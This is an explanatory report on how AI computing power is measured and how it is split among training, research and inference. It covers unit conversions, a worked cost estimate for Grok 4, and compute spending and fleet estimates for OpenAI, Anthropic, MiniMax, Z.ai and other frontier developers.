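# Demand for AI computing power: training, inference, and use in robots and industry

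## What counts as training, inference and deployment, and how is computing power measured?

Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), usually called "compute", is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that AI models require. Companies use it to develop models, to run finished models for customers and staff, and to control machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Most of the chips are in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of them along with their cooling and power supply. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The data centres that house such chips had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State.

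How this capacity is divided among its uses affects forecasts of electricity and chip demand, and it matters for laws that attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Companies disclose little about the division, and the figures they do publish use different units, so both the categories and the units need clear definitions.

### The life of a model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the developer feeds data through the model, evaluates its predictions, adjusts the weights and repeats. Inference means sending a query to a trained model and receiving its output. Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text or code.

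Researchers begin work on a new model with experiments, mostly at small scale, to try out designs, data mixtures and settings. Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and its weights come to hold most of its general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching a goal, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests.

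The final training run consists of the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that produce the released version of a model. Research compute is a much broader category that includes experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Meta, for example, used 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

The compute used for a model's final training run can fall while the total used to develop it rises, so whether demand appears to grow can depend on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

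Deployment begins when somebody puts the model to use. Serving means inference for outside users, whether they pay or not. Developers also run their own models internally, for example to write code. In a robot or a car, inference often has to happen inside the machine, since a vehicle cannot wait for a distant data centre before it brakes. The chips that do this work are on-board compute, and the training of the same model normally takes place in a data centre. (Chip analysts use "deployment" in another sense, for the installation of chips after their sale.)

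### Where the categories overlap

The most important overlap between training and inference is reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and a training step then adjusts the model's weights. Producing the attempts is inference and uses the same arithmetic as answering a customer. This part of training has been growing. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Models also run during training for other reasons, such as supervising it. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as its first model trained with other models in a significant supervising role.

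A developer can therefore correctly give two different figures for the share of its compute used for inference, one based on the operation the chips perform and the other on the purpose of the work. Published estimates mostly go by purpose and separate research and development from inference for users, so inference done during reinforcement learning counts as research and development.

Use by a developer's own staff raises the same difficulty. According to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A coding agent is a model that writes and tests software over many steps, and running one is entirely inference. But a company that books costs by purpose will count a researcher's use of an agent as research. If such use keeps growing, the research share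 in company accounts could rise even as a growing share of the chips runs only inference.

Other disputed cases concern which company the compute should be attributed to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and estimates that this choice may shift its figures for their compute by 10–25%. Because this hosted capacity is used only to serve models, leaving it out also makes a developer look more research-heavy.

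Much AI has nothing to do with chatbots. Meta chooses posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram with large transformer models, the same design that underlies language models, trained on thousands of chips. These recommenders need both training and inference, but they are not frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed off-hand that recommenders use 50–60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI excludes recommenders from its figures for the AI laboratories of Meta and Google, though it concedes that the line is not clean and that it has no definition of a "frontier" use. It also names image and audio generation, biology and robotics as likely users of compute outside the leading laboratories. A split between training and inference for the world's AI chips therefore covers a wider range of uses than a split for OpenAI alone.

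### Four measures

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, describes where the training totals come from. Some developers report them. Otherwise, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, and uses chip numbers, cost or benchmark scores when details are scarce. The 90% interval for an estimate extends a factor of 3 either way if the database grades it "confident", a factor of 10 if "likely" and a factor of 31 if "speculative". Training compute here includes pretraining and fine-tuning but not experiments.

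Because fleets contain many kinds of chip, analysts convert their capacity into **H100-equivalents (H100e)**, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI does this by comparing chips' peak speeds in 8-bit operations, which for the H100 is 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second. The number of bits is the precision with which the chip stores each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, and at 16 bits the H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP per second. Dividing the FLOP of a 16-bit training run by the 8-bit speed therefore gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of two. For this reason, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) used 16-bit speeds to compare data centres with the run that produced GPT-4.

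Peak arithmetic speed is a poorer guide to inference, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. By an index in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that takes these into account, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counts in H100e can also refer to either the chips a company owns or the chips that are running, and chips typically take one and a half to six months to start running after they are sold.

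**Gigawatts.** Developers often describe their capacity by the electric power it can draw. The figure may cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole building, including cooling. Whole-building power divided by IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and is always above 1. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 as IT power and converts it into about 1.74 million H100e; if OpenAI meant the whole building, the result could be just over 1 million. Power capacity also overstates consumption. Newkirk and colleagues found that servers with eight H100s drew at most 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts during training, even under demanding work.

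Companies account for computing power in dollars, but the figure may be the price of the chips, the cost of the data centre around them, or the rent a developer pays to a cloud company. Epoch AI notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. Rent covers those costs and the cloud company's profit.

The exchange rates between these measures differ by chip, as the figures in Epoch AI's documentation show.

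| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt | Cost per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | about 690 | $1.30 (rent, August 2025) |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | about 1,210 | $1.30 (rent, August 2025) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | about 750 | no figure |
| Google TPU (fleet average) | varies | varies | about 1,010 | under $1 (Google's own cost, a rough inference) |

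Research's share of a developer's computing power depends on the unit of measurement and the chips used, even when the developer's priorities stay the same. Suppose a developer gives half of its IT power to research on GB200 chips and the other half to serving users on older H100s. Research then has 50% of the power, 41% of the chips, 64% of the H100e and, at the rents in the table, 64% of the cost. If the developer instead served users on its own TPUs at $1 per H100e-hour, research would still have 50% of the power, but 55% of the H100e and 61% of the cost.

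Comparisons between real companies show the same spread. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but at the end of the year it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity and, by Epoch AI's median estimates, 68% of its H100e. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the spending covers a whole year and the capacity is measured on a single date. Anthropic also relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, which may cost less. The power figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors about a competitor, so it deserves some suspicion.

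Some disclosures omit the unit. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and Epoch AI could not establish whether she meant power, money or chip capacity.

### The size of one run

A single large run shows how the units fit together. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Grok 4 is about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. No chip sustains its peak speed in training, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, so the calculation needs a utilisation rate, here an assumed 35%:

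chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

= 5×10²⁶ ÷ (9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million

On 200,000 chips, about the number of H100-generation chips in xAI's first large data centre near Memphis, that takes 84 days. A fleet of 1.74 million H100e, the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, could in principle do it in under 10 days, or less than 3% of a year's capacity. (No developer would run one job across a whole fleet, which is spread over many sites.)

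The answer is sensitive to the utilisation rate. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which involves inference and so keeps the chips' arithmetic units less busy. If half of the FLOP in this example went to reinforcement learning at 20% utilisation, the run would need about 550 million chip-hours, or 115 days on the 200,000 chips. A run with more inference can therefore need more chip-hours than another with the same FLOP.

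Epoch AI's own estimate of the hardware time for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and an assumed scale-up. Combined with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, this implies that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above the range in the cost estimates. Some use of 8-bit arithmetic would explain the higher rate, as would an error in either number. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague.

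Epoch AI derived the run's energy use and cost from the 246 million chip-hours. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to account for other hardware, by 1.2 for PUE and by about three-quarters for the ratio of actual to peak draw, which is close to the 76% that Newkirk and colleagues measured. The result is 310 gigawatt-hours. At rents of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million. At the same rents, 400 million chip-hours would cost roughly $800 million, so the choice of utilisation rate alone changes the estimated cost by more than $300 million.

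In July 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI then announced, according to Axios, that GPT-6 Astra came from the company's own largest run, which used more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, these were Grace Blackwell chips. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100e and, at 35% utilisation, would pass 5×10²⁶ FLOP after 66 days. Astra's run may well have been larger than Grok 4's, but we can't confirm this without knowing how long it lasted.

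## How do frontier developers divide their computing power today?

The most detailed public accounts of AI compute spending concern four developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The accounts vary in reliability. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai filed theirs because they were selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not listed, so outsiders depend on leaks and on investor documents that journalists saw. Even the filed accounts use categories that do not exactly match the uses of compute, so analysts have to estimate some of the breakdown.

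### OpenAI

Epoch AI used reports in The Information and The New York Times to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get about $5 billion for research compute in the broad sense. Inference was then 26% of total compute spending, or 23% if the research cost was spread over three years.

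The documents behind these reports date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI found the total plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses. The inference figure leaves out whatever Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron, who writes a newsletter sceptical of AI companies' finances, reported on documents he had seen about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, whose data centres supplied OpenAI's compute in 2024. According to these documents, OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud cost $3.77 billion that year, about twice the amount in the investor documents. The quarterly bill rose from $547 million at the start of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The bill for the first half of 2025 was $5.02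 billion, whereas press reports put OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, at $2.5 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times.

Leaked inference bills total $8.79 billion over six quarters, roughly twice the figure of about $4.5 billion that others reported for the same period. Zitron concludes that inference cost nearly three times the reported amount, but he compares seven quarters of leaked bills with six quarters of reported costs.

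He could not explain the discrepancy. Forecasting error can't be the main reason, because the leaked bills for the first three quarters of 2024 total $2.3 billion, more than the $1.8 billion expected for the whole year. Different definitions are a more likely explanation. OpenAI may exclude the cost of running ChatGPT for free users from its cost of revenue, as Anthropic appears to do with free use of its own model. The Azure bill may also include inference that OpenAI used for research, such as generating training data or producing attempts for reinforcement learning. In either case, the leaked bill and the reported cost of revenue could both be correct.

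The leaked documents may also be incomplete. They record $866 million in payments to Microsoft up to September 2025 under an agreement that gives Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which implies revenue of at least $4.3 billion in nine months. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that audited accounts, which later leaked through Zitron and which the Financial Times verified, put revenue for all of 2025 at $13.07 billion. OpenAI is very unlikely to have earned two-thirds of the year's revenue in the last three months. Microsoft also owes OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models, and Zitron says his figures may leave out those payments.

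The estimate for 2024 depends heavily on the source. If the leaked bill is right, inference was either 43% or 55% of OpenAI's compute spending. The lower figure assumes the extra inference came on top of $5 billion for research, and the higher one assumes it was part of that $5 billion.

The split for 2025 is similarly uncertain. OpenAI had projected about $9 billion for research compute. If cost of revenue had merely stayed at its first-half level, it would have reached $5 billion for the year, or 36% of the combined total. The leaked Azure bill had reached $8.67 billion by the end of September. At the third-quarter rate, it would have passed $12 billion by December, or 58% of the combined total. A roughly even split lies between these two estimates.

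The audited accounts provide a partial check on the higher figure. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, or at most about $17 billion. If that included a full 20% revenue share, about $2.6 billion, then $12.3 billion of Azure inference would leave only about $2 billion for research on Microsoft's chips. OpenAI would then have had to rent most of its research compute elsewhere. Otherwise, either some of the "inference" was research or the leaked bill is too high.

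### Anthropic

Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The figures are from its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares. Anthropic made the S-1 public on 26 October 2026.

Anthropic's spending on compute falls under three main cost lines. Cost of revenue is what the company pays to run its model Claude for paying customers. Research and development (R&D) covers training, experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing is mostly fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, but it also seems to include the compute for free access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the split by subtracting cost of revenue and the highest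 possible cost of free access from total compute, which gives the minimum that could have gone to R&D.

| Accounting line | Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | Claude for paying customers | $1.02 billion (at most 44%) | $2.38 billion (at most 27%) | Filed |
| Sales and marketing | Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion (5%) | at most $0.64 billion (7%) | Estimated |
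| R&D | Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion (51%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) | Estimated |
| All lines | All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |

The 27% is an upper limit because it counts all cost of revenue as compute, and that line may also include customer support or payment fees. The upper limit for free access is probably well above the true figure too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, and the limit for free access in that period equals almost all of that amount. Serving paying and free users together used at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 49% a year earlier.

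Over the same year Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, its cost of revenue 2.3-fold and its R&D compute about five-fold. Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in early 2025, and 85 cents a year later. Greater efficiency helped, but limited supply also held down serving costs. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its total does not follow demand from month to month, and the company says that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. The serving share therefore understates how much inference customers would have bought. Despite this unmet demand, Anthropic gave about two-thirds of its computing capacity to research and internal use.

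The split also depends on an allocation method that Anthropic does not disclose. The company runs its chips as one shared resource, so a chip that serves customers at midday can run experiments at night. It has to decide which expense line to charge for the hours when chips stand ready for a surge in demand. If a different method moved a tenth of all compute, about $0.9 billion, from R&D to cost of revenue, the serving share would rise from 27% to 37%, while the revenue left after serving costs would fall only from 85% to 80%. An investor might barely notice the change, but a forecast of inference demand based on the accounts would be quite different. Companies about to sell shares also have a reason to prefer methods that keep cost of revenue low.

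The two-thirds research share includes inference as well as training. More than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 came from Claude, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the accounts place all of that inference under R&D. Its cost is hard to tell because the filed totals don't separate it from experiments and training runs. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price listed in Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that describes the project, this would have cost an outside customer about $10,000. Coding agents run all day by thousands of employees would cost far more.

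The S-1 can also be used to check an earlier leak. Epoch AI based its 2025 estimates for Anthropic, which it called "somewhat speculative", on a report by The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies $2.7 billion for inference, for a total of $6.8 billion. Anthropic has since reported $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the final quarter. The leaked total fits the filed accounts well, since spending was about $2.0 billion in the quarter before and, by subtraction from the filed totals, about $3.4 billion in the quarter after. The implied inference share of 40% also falls between the limits of 44% for early 2025 and 27% for early 2026, but this is a weaker check because both are upper limits.

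### Anthropic's third quarter

The first version of Anthropic's filing ran to the end of June, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter on 2 November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion between July and September, more than in the whole first half. The nine-month total was $18.808 billion, over half of the company's operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

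Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it paid for chips rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays for similar capacity under long contracts. It also cited $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Roughly half of the quarter's compute bill was at the higher price, so spending is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic was using. The bill rose 78% from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If short-term compute cost 50% more per chip, and the second quarter included none of it, capacity grew by about 48%.

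Serving's share of the higher bill may well have risen in the third quarter, because Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted capacity. The total bill alone can't confirm this. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, but Sacra points out that this ratio includes research as well as serving, so it can't establish the margin on customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, before cheaper capacity arrives under contracts and leases worth about $895 billion.

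The interim statements are unaudited. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration effective on 18 November, but this does not mean the SEC vouches for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before, carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

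MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their prospectuses allow a more direct split between research compute and inference than Anthropic's accounts do. Epoch AI took its figures from the two prospectuses. In the table below, the inference share is inference divided by the sum of inference and research compute.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Inference share | Basis |
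|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Press reports, part estimated |
| OpenAI, 2024, with the Azure leak | $3.0–5 billion | $3.77 billion | 43–55% | Leaked bill, part estimated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at most 34% | Filed total, estimated split |
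| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Filed |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Filed |

A developer has to pay for research before it has many customers, so small companies should devote a large share of their computing power to research, and the share going to inference should rise as revenue grows. Z.ai, with revenue of $27 million in the half-year, and MiniMax, with $53 million in nine months, fit this pattern. But Anthropic's inference share fell during a year in which its revenue grew 14-fold. Research budgets evidently grow too, as successful developers raise money and spend much of it on more research.

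The $183 million figure for Z.ai covers only fees to outside compute providers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment itself, and counting it would raise total compute spending, but the prospectus does not list that amount separately.

### Final training runs within research compute

Research compute includes much more than the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

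The denominators are the research totals of $5 billion, $141 million and $216 million from the press reports on OpenAI and the two prospectuses. The numerators are estimates, because none of the companies reports what its final runs cost. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model into chip-hours, as in the Grok 4 example above, and multiplied by a price per chip-hour.

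They used the peak speed of the H800, an Nvidia chip that matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower memory and connections. They again assumed 15–35% utilisation in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. The same run costs $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $56 million at 15% and $3.00. These two assumptions alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of nearly five, and uncertainty about the FLOP count widens the range further.

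To carry this uncertainty through to the totals, they ran a simulation of 50,000 draws. Each draw uses the same utilisation and price for every model, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This is cautious because errors on different models can't cancel out. They also matched each year of spending to models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

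Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's most expensive model, from the chips used to train it, because it had better evidence about those than about the FLOP. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, ran for 90 to 165 days at the same range of prices. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of the $480 million that makes up OpenAI's 9.6% share. Setting every assumption to its lower limit reduces the cost to $130 million and the share to about 4%, while setting them all to their upper limits raises the cost to $1.2 billion and the share to about 26%. Either extreme is unlikely, because all three assumptions would have to be far off in the same direction.

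MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02, whose training cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to OpenAI's. This understates the share because the research budget in the denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

Two details in Epoch AI's work need clearing up. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and the missing quarter cost $30 million, the final-run share would be below 19%, not 22.6%. The study also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement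 learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about three times lower, which would make each FLOP of reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. That matters little for models trained mostly by pretraining, but developers have since moved more of their compute to reinforcement learning.

These shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than a large final run, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so each dollar spent on them yields fewer FLOP. If final runs used chips at 30% of peak speed and everything else used them at 15%, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of the FLOP. This difference matters for laws that set thresholds in FLOP.

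Denain and Wu conclude that the finding for OpenAI in 2024 was not a fluke, and the evidence supports their main point. Final runs come out as a minority even under assumptions chosen to make them large. If Hailuo 02 had cost the full $51 million, MiniMax's share would still be about 46%. Three companies are enough to show that this is not peculiar to one rich American laboratory, but too few to establish a typical percentage. The three estimates are also not fully independent. The same analysts made them all, using the same range of prices and, apart from GPT-4.5, similar assumptions about utilisation, so an error in those would push the estimates in the same direction.

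The differences between the companies are even weaker evidence. A developer that follows others should be able to skip many of their failed experiments and so spend a larger part of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the comparison inconclusive.

All three estimates cover spending before October 2025. Anthropic's S-1 gives a newer and much larger total, but the final-run costs of its 2026 models are unknown. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. One run of that size would have been about 8% of the at least $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have had to pay for three such runs in those six months for final runs to reach about a quarter of the total.

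## How much of the world's AI computing power do frontier developers use?

The five developers with the most computing power probably used a little over a third of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). Only OpenAI has published the size of its fleet over time, in gigawatts. Estimates for the other four combine chip sales, leaked figures, studies of individual data centres and some guesswork.

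Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for all five in September. Each comes from a simulation like Denain and Wu's, with uncertain inputs such as power capacity or rental prices. The published estimate is the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The estimates cover all the chips available to a developer, including idle ones.

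### OpenAI's fleet, step by step

OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts the 2025 figure for possible errors. Rounding could have moved it by up to 50 megawatts either way, and OpenAI's own count could be somewhat off. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, in which case the model divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. The median result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291. The lower limit is so far from the median mainly because of that 10% chance.

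The model then estimates which chips used this power. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia chips in 2025 and mostly rents them on multi-year contracts, so the model assumes that the mix of chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide its reported revenue among chip types, then uses prices to estimate the number of chips.

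The model matches OpenAI's additions to Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier, to allow for installation time. The lag matters because Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, around the end of 2024, after two years dominated by the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A longer lag means that OpenAI received more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in 2025. Uncertainty about the lag alone can change the estimate by about 16% in either direction.

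The last step converts power into chips and chips into H100e. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power and a GB200 for 1,833, and the model adds about 14% for other computing equipment. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. For every 100 Blackwells, the calculation is:

148 Hoppers × 1,453 W = 215 kW, which supply 148 H100e

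100 Blackwells × 2,090 W = 209 kW, which supply 253 H100e

The two chip generations used about the same amount of power, but the Blackwells supplied 63% of the capacity. Together they provide about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for all 1,950 megawatts. The published median is lower, at 1.74 million with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, partly because OpenAI also had older A100 chips, which provide much less computing power per watt.

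Epoch AI checked its power-based estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by rental prices at the time. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though the interval for the spending estimate includes the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on specific dates, while deriving a year-end figure from annual spending requires further assumptions.

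The implied price is another check. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, it averaged about 900,000, and $16.3 billion comes to roughly $2.07 per H100e-hour. That is close to the 2024 price of H100s on one-year contracts, which was a little over $2 an hour. Long contracts cost only about $1.30 an hour by August 2025, but OpenAI was still paying for capacity it had ordered earlier, and its cloud bill may include more than chip time.

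### Estimates for all five developers

| Developer | End of 2024, million H100e | End of 2025, million H100e | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

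SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which SpaceX has described in detail. The sites had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented and smaller facilities. The total in Epoch AI's documentation, 635,000, is slightly higher than the sum of these figures because it allows a one-in-three chance that some of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running.

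Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo about its competitor. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips used roughly half of that power and that Nvidia and Google chips used the rest. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%, so the power figure matters much more than the mix of chips. Some independent evidence supports the power figure. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses had another 200,000. Since Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips, a total above one million H100e is credible.

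### How Google and Meta allocate their chips

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest intervals because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes and do not publish the split. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in TPUs, its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates about 3.4 million of this was running.

The only official evidence on the split is the finance chief's figure of around half for Google Cloud in 2025. An article reported this as the company's expectation, so it may not match what happened. In February 2026 Google forecast "just over half" for the new year. The Cloud half is not all for outside customers, because Google Cloud also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main model. DeepMind therefore uses part of each half:

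DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

The 35% is DeepMind's estimated share of Cloud's chips, and the 57% is its estimated share of the chips Google keeps for internal use. Epoch AI says both estimates involve significant guesswork. For the Cloud estimate, it reasons that Gemini needed less than a million H100e for business customers, because Google probably had fewer such customers than OpenAI or Anthropic.

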